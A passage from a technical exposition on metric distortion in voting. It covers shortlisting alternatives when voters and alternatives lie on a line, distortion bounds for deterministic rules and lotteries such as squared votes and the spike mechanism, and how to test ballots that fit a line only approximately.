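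Only three programs remain, one for each number of voters to the left of d. The second embedding solves the one in which voter 6 is to the left of d and voter 2 is to the right. In this case, voters 5 and 3 gain as much from c as voters 2 and 4 gain from d, so they cancel out. Alternative d therefore wins exactly when the average position of voters 7, 1 and 6 is to the right of the midpoint of c and d. In that embedding, the average is 16 and the midpoint is 15, so d wins.

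Sometimes every program fails, and then the shortlist contains an alternative that can never win. Consider seven voters and five alternatives, listed in the order of the voters:

| Number of voters | Ballot | Preferences used | Condition on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b c d a e | d over a, b over c | d − c < b − a |
| 2 | c b d a e | | |
| 1 | c d b a e | d over b, a over e | b − a < e − d |
| 1 | c d e b a | e over b, c over d | e − d < c − b |
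| 2 | d c e b a | | |

The median voter's ballot is c d b a e, so their favourite is c. One voter prefers b to c and two prefer d to c, so the shortlist is c and d. The three conditions on the gaps form a chain that requires the gap between c and d to be narrower than the gap between b and c, so the midpoint of b and d is to the left of c. The first three voters all prefer b to d, so they are to the left of this midpoint and therefore of c. Each of them is nearer to c than to d by the full gap between c and d. Only two voters prefer d to c, and each is nearer to d by at most that gap, so c has the lower total in every embedding. One such embedding has a to e at 0, 2, 6, 7 and 10 and the voters at 3.75, 4.25, 4.25, 4.75, 6.25, 7 and 7.

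The two-alternative limit is therefore a worst-case guarantee. The linear programs can sometimes improve on it because they use the full ranking on every ballot, while the counting step uses only the preferences between X and its neighbours.

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2016), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, describe a linear program that needs no case distinction, because its unknowns are the distances themselves and there are no absolute values to remove. For a given alternative and rival, it searches all metric spaces that fit the ballots. A metric space is any system of distances in which a detour is never shorter than the direct way. Many of these spaces are not lines, so the answer can differ from the answer for a line. For the seven voters in the last table, d could have the lowest total distance in such a space if the five voters who prefer c were almost equally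 far from all the alternatives and the other two were at d.

### Positions in a plane

The reduction holds only if the positions really are on a line, and ballots can fit a line even when the positions aren't on one. Banihashem and colleagues show this with a family of profiles for any number of alternatives. For three alternatives, the ballots are a b c, b a c and c b a, the same ones for which b was optimal in every embedding on a line.

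Suppose that the voters and alternatives are points in a plane, with a at (−10, 1), b at (−10, 2) and c at (10, 4). The first voter is at (0, 1), the second at (0, 2) and the third at (10, 4), the same point as c. The first voter is 10 from a, about 10.05 from b and about 10.44 from c, which matches the first ballot, and the other two voters' distances match their ballots too. The total distances are about 40.3 for a, 40.1 for b and 20.6 for c. So c is optimal, although the reduction removed it.

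By symmetry, a can also be optimal. We put a and the first voter on the right-hand side and leave everything else where the construction had it, with the second and third voters in the middle column. The same ballots therefore allow any of the three alternatives to be the only optimal one. With m alternatives, even a list of m − 1 can miss the optimal one. A vote counter who shortlists two alternatives therefore relies on an assumption about the world that the test for an embedding can refute but not confirm.

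### Other measures of the group's cost

The reduction also depends on comparing alternatives by total distance. A town choosing a site for an emergency shelter might instead want the longest journey to be as short as possible.

Only the first and last voters affect the largest distance to a point, because nobody else can be farther from it than both of them. If they stand at l and r, with midpoint h = (l + r)/2, the largest distance to a point y is |y − h| + (r − l)/2. The second term is the same for every site, so the best site for the shelter is the one nearest to h, or h itself if the shelter can go anywhere. *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games* (2026) uses the same midpoint for two people whose distances count equally, and the median point when the aim is the lowest total.

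The midpoint h can be far from the median voter. Suppose that five voters stand at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 38, and there are five sites:

| Site | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Total distance | **48** | 58 | 88 | 118 | 152 |
| Largest distance | 38 | 28 | **19** | 29 | 39 |

The median voter is at 3 and favours a. One voter prefers b to a, so the shortlist for the lowest total distance is a and b. The midpoint between the first and last voters is 19.5, and the site with the smallest maximum distance to any voter is c, which is not on the shortlist and is no voter's favourite.

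No other list of fixed length always contains the best site for this measure either. The ballots in this example are four copies of a b c d e and one e d c b a. They allow the first voter to be anywhere to the left of 5 and the last voter anywhere to the right of 35, so h can be anywhere on the line. For example, if the first voter moves to −40, h is at −1 and a is the best site. Each of the five sites is best for some position of the first and last voters, and the same is true of ballots like these with any number of sites.

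Banihashem and colleagues have a positive result for the largest distance when the group can open several sites and each voter uses the nearest. Four sites are always enough to ensure that nobody travels farther than the farthest voter would to the best single site. The four are the first and last voters' favourites and the next alternative inward from each. In the example, these are a, b, d and e, which leaves out c. With all four open, nobody travels farther than 4, compared with 19 if only c is open.

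The two measures can also disagree about c and d in the seven example ballots. In the second embedding, d has the lower total, but c has the smaller largest distance. The farthest voter from c is voter 4, at 15, and the farthest from d is voter 5, at 15.2. Goel and colleagues connect the two measures by adding up only the k largest distances. This sum is the largest distance when k = 1 and the total when k is the number of voters. In this embedding, c has the lower sum only when k = 1. When k = 2, the sums are 29 for c and 26.2 for d.

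Anshelevich and Postl also study the median of the voters' distances to an alternative, which ignores how far away the more distant half of the voters are. The alternative with the lowest median distance need not be next to the median voter. Suppose five voters stand at 0, 1, 10, 30 and 31, with a at 5, b at 8, c at 9 and d at 13. The median voter, at 10, likes c best, and c has the lowest total distance. Its neighbours are b and d. The median distance is 5 for a, 8 for b, 9 for c and 13 for d. By this measure a is best, because it stands in the middle of the three leftmost voters, who are a majority.

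## Choosing between the two remaining alternatives

In the seven-voter example, c is optimal in some embeddings and d in others. The vote counter has to choose one of them or draw lots, and any method will sometimes get it wrong. Distortion measures how bad the mistake can be. For a given profile, the distortion of an alternative is the largest ratio, over all embeddings that fit the ballots, of its total distance from the voters to the optimal alternative's total distance from them. The distortion of a lottery is defined the same way, using its expected total distance. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest distortion of its outcome on any profile.

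### A tied vote

Suppose that a is at 0, b is at 10, one voter prefers a and the other prefers b. The ballots fit both of these arrangements:

| Voter who prefers a | Voter who prefers b | Total distance of a | Total distance of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | just right of 5 | about 5 | about 15 |
| just left of 5 | 10 | about 15 | about 5 |

A deterministic rule, which doesn't draw lots, must elect either a or b. Whichever it elects, there is an arrangement in which the winner's total is almost three times the optimal total. Therefore, no deterministic rule can have a distortion below 3.

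A lottery can do better. If it elects b with probability p, its expected total is 1 + 2p times the optimal total in the first row and 3 − 2p times the optimal total in the second. The larger of these factors is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 2, so no lottery has a distortion below 2. Both limits hold for any number of alternatives, since a rule also has to handle profiles with only two.

### Electing the median voter's favourite

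Electing X, the median voter's favourite, achieves a distortion of 3, the best possible for a deterministic rule. To see why, let W be an optimal alternative at distance D from X, and suppose that h voters prefer X to W and k voters prefer W to X.

- Each of the h voters is at least D/2 from W, so the total for W is at least hD/2.
- Replacing W with X adds at most D to the distance of each of the k voters and nothing to the distance of the others, so the total for X is at most kD higher.

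The total for X is therefore at most 1 + 2k/h times the total for W. No alternative beats X by a majority, so k is at most h and the ratio is at most 3. The only property of the line this argument uses is that X doesn't lose to W.

With c as X and d as W, the formula gives 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 2.5. On a line, we can improve on this by using the voters who prefer the excluded neighbour. Let Z be the remaining rival, on the right of X, and let D now be the distance between X and Z. The voters fall into three groups:

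| Group | Number | Distance to X minus distance to Z | Distance to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer Z to X | r | at most D | at least 0 |
| Prefer the excluded neighbour to X | l | exactly −D | more than D |
| Prefer X to both | s | less than 0 | more than D/2 |

Adding up the columns, X's total exceeds Z's by at most (r − l)D, and Z's total is at least (l + s/2)D. Choosing X therefore costs at most

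1 + 2(r − l)/(s + 2l)

times the optimum. In the example, r = 3, l = 2 and s = 2, so c costs at most 4/3 times as much as d.

The remaining preferences on the ballots lower this ratio further. A ratio of 4/3 would require voters 5 and 3 to stand at c, voters 7 and 1 halfway between c and d, and voters 6, 2 and 4 at d. But if voter 6 stands at d, e must be at least as far from d as c is, because voter 6 prefers c to e. Voter 4 prefers e to d, so voter 4 must stand at least halfway from d to e rather than at d. The other ballots likewise require voters 5 and 2 to stand farther out.

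The linear programs that tested whether d can ever win also give the exact worst case, if they fix the total for d at 1 and maximise the total for c. For c the limit is 11/9, about 1.22. For d it is 2. These arrangements reach the two limits:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | Voters 5, 3, 7, 1, 6, 2, 4 | Total for c | Total for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst for c | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 5, 10, 15, 15, 20, 25, 25 | 55 | 45 |
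| Worst for d | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20 | 30 | 60 |

Some points coincide and some voters are indifferent in these arrangements, but shifting the points slightly turns each one into an embedding with almost the same totals. If the vote counter must name a winner without drawing lots, c is the safer choice.

### A lottery with squared votes

Anshelevich and Postl's algorithm reaches the limit of 2 for lotteries. It first narrows the choice as in the previous section. If only X is left, it elects X. Otherwise, if x voters prefer X to Z and z voters prefer Z to X, it elects

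- X with probability x²/(x² + z²)
- Z with probability z²/(x² + z²).

In the example, four voters prefer c to d and three prefer d to c, so the algorithm elects c with probability 16/25 and d with probability 9/25.

To prove that the distortion is at most 2, suppose first that X is optimal. By the argument with h and k, Z costs at most 1 + 2x/z times as much as X. The expected total is therefore at most

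1 + z²/(x² + z²) × 2x/z = 1 + 2xz/(x² + z²)

times the optimum. Since (x − z)² is never negative, 2xz is at most x² + z², and the ratio is at most 2. If Z is optimal, exchanging x and z gives the same bound.

Weighting by squares balances the two possible mistakes. Wrongly electing Z gives an excess of up to 2x/z times the optimum, and wrongly electing X gives an excess of up to 2z/x times the optimum. For the expected excess to be the same in these two worst cases, the probabilities of electing Z and X must be in the ratio z² to x².

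For a particular profile, another choice may be safer than the squared-vote lottery. In the example, that lottery has a distortion of 1 + 9/25 = 1.36, because the social cost of d can be twice that of c, while electing c outright has a distortion of 1.22. The best lottery for these ballots elects d with probability 2/11, which gives 13/11, about 1.18, whichever of the two is optimal. The algorithm does not find this lottery because it uses only the vote between c and d, and the other preferences show that d is the riskier choice.

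### Voters with a clear favourite

All the worst cases above involve voters who are almost indifferent. For α between 0 and 1, Anshelevich and Postl call a voter α-decisive if their favourite is at most α times as far away as their second choice. Every voter is 1-decisive. A 0-decisive voter has the same position as their favourite, as when a committee elects one of its own members and everyone ranks themselves first.

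If all voters are α-decisive, the best possible distortion for a lottery falls from 2 to 1 + α. A voter whose favourite is X must then be at least D/(1 + α) from Z, rather than D/2, where D is the distance between X and Z. With a at 0 and b at 10 again, and α = 1/2, a voter who prefers b must be at least 20/3 from a. If that voter is exactly 20/3 from a and the other voter stands at a, the total distances are 20/3 for a and 40/3 for b, a ratio of 2 instead of 3. Choosing a or b with equal probability then gives a distortion of 1.5.

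The algorithm needs adjusted probabilities to reach 1 + α. It elects Z with probability

((1 + α)z² − (1 − α)xz) / ((1 + α)(x² + z²) − 2(1 − α)xz),

which is the squared-vote formula when α = 1. The published formula needs one correction, because it is negative when (1 + α)z is less than (1 − α)x. For example, this happens if five voters prefer X, two prefer Z and α = 1/4. In such cases X is certain to have the lower total. Each of the five is nearer to X by at least 0.6D, or 3D altogether, while the other two are nearer to Z by at most 2D altogether. The vote counter should then simply elect X.

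Decisiveness is an assumption about the voters, but voters could also give information about it on their ballots. In *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026), voters also report how strong their preferences are. Suppose they mark a preference as strong if the preferred alternative is at most half as far away as the other. In the earlier tied vote, with a at 0 and b at 3, suppose that only the voter who prefers b marks the preference as strong. This voter must be between 2 and 6. The other voter's preference is not strong, so they must be between 1 and 1.5, or at −3 or farther left. The worst case for b now has the voters at −3 and 2, where the total distances are 5 for a and 7 for b. The mark therefore reduces the distortion of electing b from 3 to 1.4.

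### Honest ballots

The squared-vote lottery can reward a voter for lying. Voter 7's true ballot is c b d a e f, and their favourite, c, wins with probability 16/25. If voter 7 instead copies voter 3's ballot, b c a d e f, the ballots still fit a line and voter 1 is still the median voter. But three voters now prefer b to c and three prefer d to c, so the algorithm elects c with certainty.

A rule is truthful if no voter can gain in this way. Random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and elects its favourite. It is truthful because a ballot matters only when it is drawn. Anshelevich and Postl prove that its distortion is at most 3 − 2/n for n voters, in any metric space. The worst case has n − 1 voters at a and one voter just past the midpoint towards b. The total distance to b is then 2n − 1 times the total distance to a. Random dictatorship elects b with probability 1/n, so the expected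 ratio is (n − 1)/n + (2n − 1)/n = 3 − 2/n. With seven voters this is about 2.71.

*On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) gives a truthful lottery with a distortion of 2 on a line. The lottery orders the voters' favourites from left to right, draws a position in that order with fixed probabilities and elects the favourite at that position. It is truthful for the same reason that a median vote is. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the winner can change the result only by voting for something to the right of the winner, which moves the result farther from that favourite.

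The probabilities are highest in the middle of the row, which is why they call the rule the spike mechanism. Electing the median vote does badly when the median voter is nearly indifferent, and random dictatorship does badly when it draws a voter at one end. The spike mechanism is a compromise between the two. For an alternative on the axis, let t be the number of voters whose favourite is that alternative or one to its left. The probability that the winner is this alternative or one to its left is

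- t/(2(n − t)) if t is at most n/2
- 3/2 − n/(2t) if t is greater than n/2.

In a large electorate, a place in the middle of the row is four times as likely as a place at either end. In the example, the probabilities are:

| Alternative | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters with this favourite | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| t | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Winner is this one or farther left | 0.200 | 0.625 | 0.917 | 1 |
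| Winner is this one | 0.200 | 0.425 | 0.292 | 0.083 |

If voter 7 votes for b instead of c, the probability of c falls from 0.425 to 0.25, so the lie no longer pays.

With only two alternatives, a minority of z voters against a majority of x gets its favourite with probability z/(2x). A higher probability would push the distortion above 2, because wrongly electing the minority's favourite can increase the total distance from the voters to the winner by up to 2x/z times the optimum. To extend the bound to any number of alternatives, Feldman and colleagues move every voter as close to the optimal alternative as their vote allows, then repeatedly shift the outermost voters inward. If the bound holds after such a shift, it also held before, so they only need to check profiles in which at most three alternatives have votes.

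The squared-vote lottery and the spike mechanism have the same worst case, but they perform differently on the seven ballots. The table compares expected totals with the optimal one in the two embeddings from the previous section, where c and d respectively were optimal:

| Rule | First embedding | Second embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter's favourite | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Squared votes | 1.03 | 1.08 |
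| Spike mechanism | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.29 | 1.22 |

The two truthful lotteries sometimes elect b or e, which are never optimal.

Feldman and colleagues also show that a truthful rule would do no better if voters reported their exact positions. Its distortion still could not be below 3 without lots or below 2 with them. With two alternatives, a truthful rule can respond only to which one each voter prefers.

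Their guarantee assumes that the order of the alternatives is public knowledge, as it is for sites along a street. If the vote counter recovers the axis from the ballots, one false ballot can mean that no axis fits them all.

### The risk of an unlucky draw

A lottery's expected total can be low even if it occasionally elects a very bad alternative. To measure this risk, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Random Dictators with a Random Referee*, use squared distortion, the largest possible expected value of the squared ratio. They prove that squared distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of alternatives for any rule that asks voters only for a fixed number of top choices, including random dictatorship and the spike mechanism.

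The difference appears even with only two alternatives, a and b. Suppose six voters are at a and the seventh is just past the midpoint towards b. The total distance to b is then nearly 13 times the total distance to a.

| Rule | Probability of b | Expected ratio | Expected squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared votes | 1/37 | 1.32 | 5.5 |
| Spike mechanism | 1/12 | 2 | 15 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/7 | 2.71 | 25 |

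As the number of voters at a increases, the values in the last column grow without limit for the spike mechanism and random dictatorship. For squared votes, they never exceed 3 + 2√2, about 5.83. If x voters prefer the optimal alternative, z prefer the other, and k = x/z, the expected squared ratio is at most (5k² + 4k + 1)/(k² + 1), which is largest at k = 1 + √2.

Electing the median voter's favourite has a squared distortion of 9, the square of 3. The squared-vote lottery is therefore better on this measure too, although a single draw can turn out much worse.

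Fain and colleagues propose another lottery, which needs only three randomly drawn voters. It elects whichever of the first two voters' favourites the third voter prefers. Its squared distortion is at most 21 in any metric space, however many voters and alternatives there are.

### How much of the order each rule needs

Electing a Condorcet winner requires only majority comparisons. With an odd number of voters on a line, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite, so the vote counter can guarantee a distortion of 3 without recovering any order. Random dictatorship doesn't need an order either, and the spike mechanism needs the axis but not the order of the voters.

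Anshelevich and Postl's algorithm recovers both orders, but with an odd number of voters the pairwise vote counts are enough for the same guarantee. X is the Condorcet winner, and the other remaining alternative is the one that gets the most votes against X. If Z is the neighbour of X on the right, any voter who prefers an alternative Y beyond Z over X is to the right of the midpoint of X and Y, and so also prefers Z over X. Z therefore gets at least as many votes against X as Y does, and the same holds on the left. So the alternative with the most votes against X is the neighbour that the algorithm keeps.

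Two kinds of tie are possible, and neither causes a problem:

- If several alternatives on the same side tie, the one nearest to X beats the others by a majority, because the median voter prefers it.
- If alternatives on opposite sides tie, X is optimal, and a squared-vote lottery between X and either of them still has an expected total of at most twice the optimum.

In the example, d gets the most votes against c, so it is again the rival.

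Pairwise counts are much less useful in arbitrary metric spaces. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, recall earlier results that neither a rule using only pairwise counts nor one that always elects some voter's favourite can have a distortion below 3 there, even if it draws lots. On a line, squared votes achieve a distortion below 3 using only pairwise counts, and the spike mechanism also gets below 3 while always electing some voter's favourite.

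### Median distance

The Condorcet winner need not have the lowest median distance, as in the previous section's five-voter example, but Anshelevich and Postl show that its median distance is at most three times the lowest.

Let W be the Condorcet winner, and let X be the alternative with the lowest median distance, M. At least half of the voters are within M of X, and a majority prefer W to X, so some voter is in both groups. This voter is within M of both alternatives, so X and W are at most 2M apart. Everyone within M of X is then within 3M of W.

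Drawing lots between a and b doesn't help when the measure is median distance. Suppose that three of four voters prefer a to b, and take the larger of the two middle distances as the median. The three voters may all stand at a, in which case the median distance is 0 for a and positive for b, so any rule that gives b a chance has an infinite ratio. The rule must therefore elect a. But with a at 0 and b at 10, the voters may stand at −30, just left of 5 (two voters) and 15. The median distance is then 15 for a and about 5 for b, a ratio of about 3.

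### Arbitrary metric spaces

The worst cases on a line also apply in any more general setting. In arbitrary metric spaces, the best distortion for a deterministic rule is still 3, but proving this took much longer because there may be no Condorcet winner. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found the first deterministic rule with distortion 3.

Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler rule, called Plurality Veto. Each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points, and the last alternative with a point wins. With the seven ballots in their original order, b, c and d start with two points each and e with one. The voters remove points from e, b, d, b, d, c and c, so c wins.

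For lotteries, the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) listed the best possible distortion as a major open question. Since then, the gap has nearly closed:

| Result for lotteries in arbitrary metric spaces | Distortion |
|---|---|
| No lottery can do better (Charikar and Ramakrishnan) | 2.1126 |
| Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu, 2024 | 2.753 |
| Frank, and independently Ye, 2026 | 2.5 |
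| Shah, 2026 | 2.1441 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2026 | 2.1248 |

The earlier rules in this table mix two lotteries. One of them, the maximal lottery, is a player's best strategy in a game where two players each name an alternative and a randomly drawn voter picks the winner. This strategy is a probability distribution over the alternatives. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best strategy is always to name it, so on a line with an odd number of voters the maximal lottery elects the median voter's favourite.

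Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, lets one player draw alternatives from the lottery a random number of times. The opponent names one alternative, and the voter picks their favourite from all of these. Cai and colleagues replace the number of draws with a more general function. They also show that always drawing two alternatives gives exactly 7/3.

Knowing that the positions are on a line therefore lowers the best distortion by at most about 0.12 for lotteries and not at all for deterministic rules. It matters more for the number of alternatives a lottery needs, because on a line two are enough to reach the optimum of 2. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that in arbitrary metric spaces a lottery between two alternatives can always achieve a distortion below 3, but only by an extremely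 small constant. No such lottery can guarantee better than 7/3. They also give a linear program that finds the best two-alternative lottery for any profile in polynomial time.

### Districts, committees and unwanted facilities

Distortion is higher if each district first elects a representative alternative and the final choice depends only on these representatives. *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2021) reports that in this setting the best deterministic rule based on rankings has a distortion of 7 on a line. It also shows that if the rule within districts has distortion α and the rule across districts has distortion β, the combined distortion is at most α + β + αβ. The best value within districts is 3. The best value across districts is 1, because the representatives are themselves alternatives and choosing the median one is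 optimal for them. The upper bound is therefore 3 + 1 + 3 = 7.

An example with two districts of two voters each shows how the losses build up. Alternative a is at 0 and b is at 10. Both voters in the first district are at a. In the second, one voter is at a and the other is just right of 5, so the district is tied. If that tie and the resulting tie between the districts both go to b, then b wins with a total distance of about 35, compared with about 5 for a.

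Electing several winners can be easier or much harder than electing one, depending on whether a voter's distance is summed over all winners or measured only to the nearest. With the sum, Babashah and colleagues show that the best distortion on a line is about 2.41 for two winners and 2.33 for three, both lower than for one. With only the nearest winner, distortion has no upper limit for three or more winners. *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences and Few Distance Queries* (2024) proves this with four alternatives a, b, c and d in that order and one voter at each. A rule that elects three must drop one. If it drops a or b, then c and d may be 1 apart while the other gaps are 1,000. Dropping d would have given a total distance of 1, but the rule's choice gives 1,000. The same argument applies in reverse if the rule drops c or d. The paper therefore also considers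 rules that ask for a few actual distances.

Sometimes a town wants a site, such as a rubbish dump, to be as far from residents as possible. *On the Distortion of Single Winner Elections with Aligned Candidates* (Fotakis and Gourvès) studies both this problem and the usual one of choosing a site close to residents, using only their rankings.

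## Ballots that fit a line only approximately

The tests for an order of the voters, an axis and an embedding accept a profile only if every ballot fits, so they reject ten thousand ballots with one that doesn't fit just as they reject ten thousand random rankings. But real voters are indifferent between some alternatives, make mistakes, and care about things other than position. When a profile fails, the vote counter needs to know how far it is from fitting a line and whether the shortlist of two alternatives still holds.

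### Ties and stray ballots

Suppose that c, a, b and d are at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and that four voters all live at 5. Each voter is 1 away from both a and b, and 3 away from both c and d. If each breaks these two ties in a different way, their ballots are a b c d, a b d c, b a c d and b a d c. These ballots have no single-crossing order, as shown in the section on the order of the voters. They do have the axis c a b d, so the vote counter can recover the order of the alternatives but not that of the voters. Voters can cast the same ballots without exact ties if they live a few metres from the point 5 and misjudge distances by a few metres.

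Allowing ties in the linear program does not help. If the inequalities require only that the preferred alternative be at least as near as the other, putting all voters and alternatives at one point satisfies them, whatever the ballots. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová describe the same difficulty in *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences* for statistical methods that choose positions to minimise error. The error is tiny if all alternatives are at one point, or on a circle with the voters near its centre, but these positions reveal nothing about the voters.

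A single stray ballot can also make the test fail. The seven example voters fit a line, but when an eighth voter with the ballot c d e f b a joined them, the profile stopped being single-crossing. Removing either the eighth voter or voter 6 repairs it, so the ballots aren't enough to tell which of the two is out of place. Without voter 6, the other seven have an embedding with a to f at 0, 1, 10, 12, 13 and 15 and voters 5, 3, 7, 1, 8, 2 and 4 at 3, 5.25, 6.25, 6.75, 9, 12 and 13. In the profiles that Chen and colleagues constructed, removing any one of the 2k voters leaves a profile that fits a line, so any voter could be the one out of place.

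### Measuring the distance from a line

One measure of how far a profile is from having a structure is the number of voters the counter would have to delete to obtain it. This makes sense if a few people misunderstood the question. If the problem is a few alternatives, such as a tax rate that voters reject on principle because it is the status quo, it is better to count deleted alternatives. A finer measure is the number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed on the ballots. In the example, one swap that puts d before c on the eighth voter's ballot is enough to make all eight ballots fit a line, for instance with a to f at positions 0, 1, 5, 6, 9 and 12.

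Some of these numbers are easy to compute and others are NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm probably doesn't exist. Elkind and colleagues collect the results:

| Smallest number of | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted voters | NP-complete | O(n³m²) |
| Deleted alternatives | O(nm³) | NP-complete |
| Swaps, in total or on the worst ballot | NP-complete | NP-complete |

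For each structure, the easy case is deleting the items that the structure puts in order. For single-peaked profiles these are the alternatives, because an algorithm can build an axis step by step and leave out any alternative that does not fit. For single-crossing profiles they are the voters, because an algorithm can build the order voter by voter in the same way.

The algorithm for deleting voters tries each voter as the left end of the order. Suppose it starts with voter 5. It draws an arrow from one voter to another if the second disagrees with voter 5 on every pair where the first does, and on at least one more. Every path of arrows is a single-crossing order, so the longest path keeps the most voters. Voter 6 disagrees with voter 5 on c–d but not on b–f, and voter 8 disagrees with voter 5 on b–f but not on c–d, so no arrow joins voters 6 and 8. The longest paths are 5, 3, 7, 1, 6,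 2, 4 and 5, 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 4, and each leaves out one voter.

Finding the fewest voters to delete to make a profile single-peaked is hard because it can encode vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of finding the fewest points of a network that touch all its links. The proof creates a voter for every point and three alternatives, a, b and c, for every link. The voters at the two ends of a link rank them c a b and b c a, and everyone else ranks them a b c. Each of the three then comes last on some ballot, so no axis exists until either one of those two voters or all the others are deleted. Removing the fewest voters therefore amounts to finding the smallest vertex cover. A fast algorithm can guarantee at most twice the minimum number of deletions. For deleting alternatives to reach a single-crossing profile, the guarantee is at most six times the minimum.

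*Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) proves that finding the fewest alternatives to delete is NP-complete even for the weaker goal of leaving no three voters who rank three alternatives in a Condorcet cycle.

The single-peaked problems are easy when the axis is known in advance, as with sites along a street. Ballots that do not fit can be discarded, or the fewest swaps needed to make a ballot fit can be computed in O(m³) time. Knowing the order of the voters helps less. Deleting voters remains easy, but deleting alternatives and finding the fewest swaps remain NP-hard.

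Elkind and colleagues listed the complexity of both kinds of deletion as open for 1-Euclidean profiles in 2022. The vote counter can still get a lower bound on the number of voters to delete, because making a profile 1-Euclidean requires deleting at least as many voters as making it single-crossing. If the remaining voters satisfy the linear program, the bound is exact.

### Testing a sample of the ballots

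When there are many voters, the counter may want to ask only some of them. No sample can determine the exact number of stray ballots, because a profile with one stray ballot looks almost the same as a profile with two. *Testing Preferential Domains using Sampling* (Dey, Nath and Shakya, 2019) therefore studies tests that only have to distinguish two clearly different possibilities.

The simplest test distinguishes a nearly single-peaked profile from random ballots. It picks any three alternatives and asks randomly drawn voters to rank them. On an axis, nobody ranks the middle one last, so two of the six possible rankings never occur. If a share ε of the voters cast random ballots and the rest fit an axis, each missing ranking has an expected share of only ε/6, compared with 1/6 in a random profile. To be wrong with probability at most δ, the test needs

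72/(1 − ε)² × ln(6/δ)

voters, however many voters and alternatives there are. For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, that is 426 voters. In a random profile, each ranking should appear about 71 times, and in a nearly single-peaked one, some ranking should appear about 7 times or fewer. The test draws the line at 39.

If the stray ballots can be anything, (1 − 3ε)² replaces (1 − ε)² and the number rises to 704. This version works only if ε is below one third. Otherwise, the stray voters could cast the two missing rankings often enough to make all six equally common. Asking voters to rank more than three alternatives raises this limit.

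It is much harder to tell a profile with a small share of stray ballots from one with a larger share. For the single-peaked case, the published test draws

64/(ε′ − ε)² × (2^m × m ln m + ln(1/δ))

ballots to distinguish a share of at most ε from one of at least ε′. With six alternatives, shares of 5% and 15%, and δ = 5%, this comes to about 4.4 million ballots. The number guarantees the result in the worst case, and smaller samples may often do. The test must also find the fewest ballots to delete from the sample, which is itself NP-complete.

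No such shortcut exists for stray alternatives. Dey and colleagues prove that distinguishing a single-peaked profile from one that becomes single-peaked only after a given share of the alternatives is deleted takes a number of questions proportional to the number of voters. One odd ballot can make many deletions necessary, and a small sample will probably miss it.

### How often rankings fit a line

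Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, took rankings from sports results, music charts and comparisons of cities, countries and universities. They drew 500 elections with 15 alternatives and 30 voters from each of twelve data sets. Only 1.3% were single-peaked and 2.3% single-crossing. Nearly all of these came from weekly rankings of martial-arts fighters, which hardly change from week to week.

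Few of the other elections were close to being single-peaked or single-crossing. Making half of the elections single-peaked would require deleting up to 23 of the 30 voters, and making half single-crossing would require deleting up to 20. Monthly song charts within one country came closer than most, since deleting five or fewer of the 15 songs was enough for half of them. Charts from different countries on the same day always required deleting at least nine songs or 21 voters.

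Most of these rankings are not ballots, but ballots don't fit an axis any better. Boehmer and Schaar cite a study that found no such structure in five-candidate presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, and another that found that 0.03% of small elections built from Netflix film ratings were single-peaked. In the 2002 Irish general election, the best axis fitted 2.87% of the ballots in Dublin West and 0.38% in Dublin North. Each constituency had nine candidates and over 10,000 voters.

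An exact fit is hard to achieve in a large electorate. Of the 362,880 possible rankings of nine alternatives, at most 37 can occur when the alternatives have fixed positions on a line, and 256 are single-peaked on a given axis. Among 10,000 voters, a few careless ones are enough to prevent an exact fit of either kind. But carelessness alone can't explain the Irish figures, which are much too low. No single axis fits the full rankings of most of those voters.

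*On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Lackner and Lackner, 2015) gives the probability that random ballots are single-peaked. With five voters and all rankings equally likely, it is 38% for three alternatives but below 0.26% for five alternatives. The same reasoning applies to the seven example ballots. Six alternatives have 360 possible axes, not counting reversals, and each fits a random ballot with probability 32/720. The chance that some axis fits seven random ballots is therefore at most 360 × (32/720)⁷, about one in eight million.

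Single-peaked profiles become likely when voters nearly agree. In the Mallows model, ballots vary around a reference ranking, and each additional swap away from it multiplies a ballot's probability by a factor φ between 0 and 1. With ten voters and five alternatives, the probability of a single-peaked profile is at least 59% for φ = 0.1, but the bound drops to 2% for φ = 0.3. Estimates of φ from real data range from 0.7 to almost 1. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of a line if all ballots are similar, as with the fighters. The evidence is stronger in the seven-voter example because voters 5 and 4 disagree on 12 of 15 pairs.

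### The shortlist when some voters are off the line

Suppose the alternatives and most voters are on a line, but k other voters are not. These voters may live away from the street, care about something besides distance, or have filled in their ballots wrongly. The total distance includes them, so the shortlist has to allow for them.

A person's distances to two alternatives differ by at most the distance between the alternatives, wherever the person is. Otherwise, going to the farther alternative by way of the nearer one would be shorter than going there directly. Each of the k voters can therefore shift the comparison of two alternatives by at most the distance between them.

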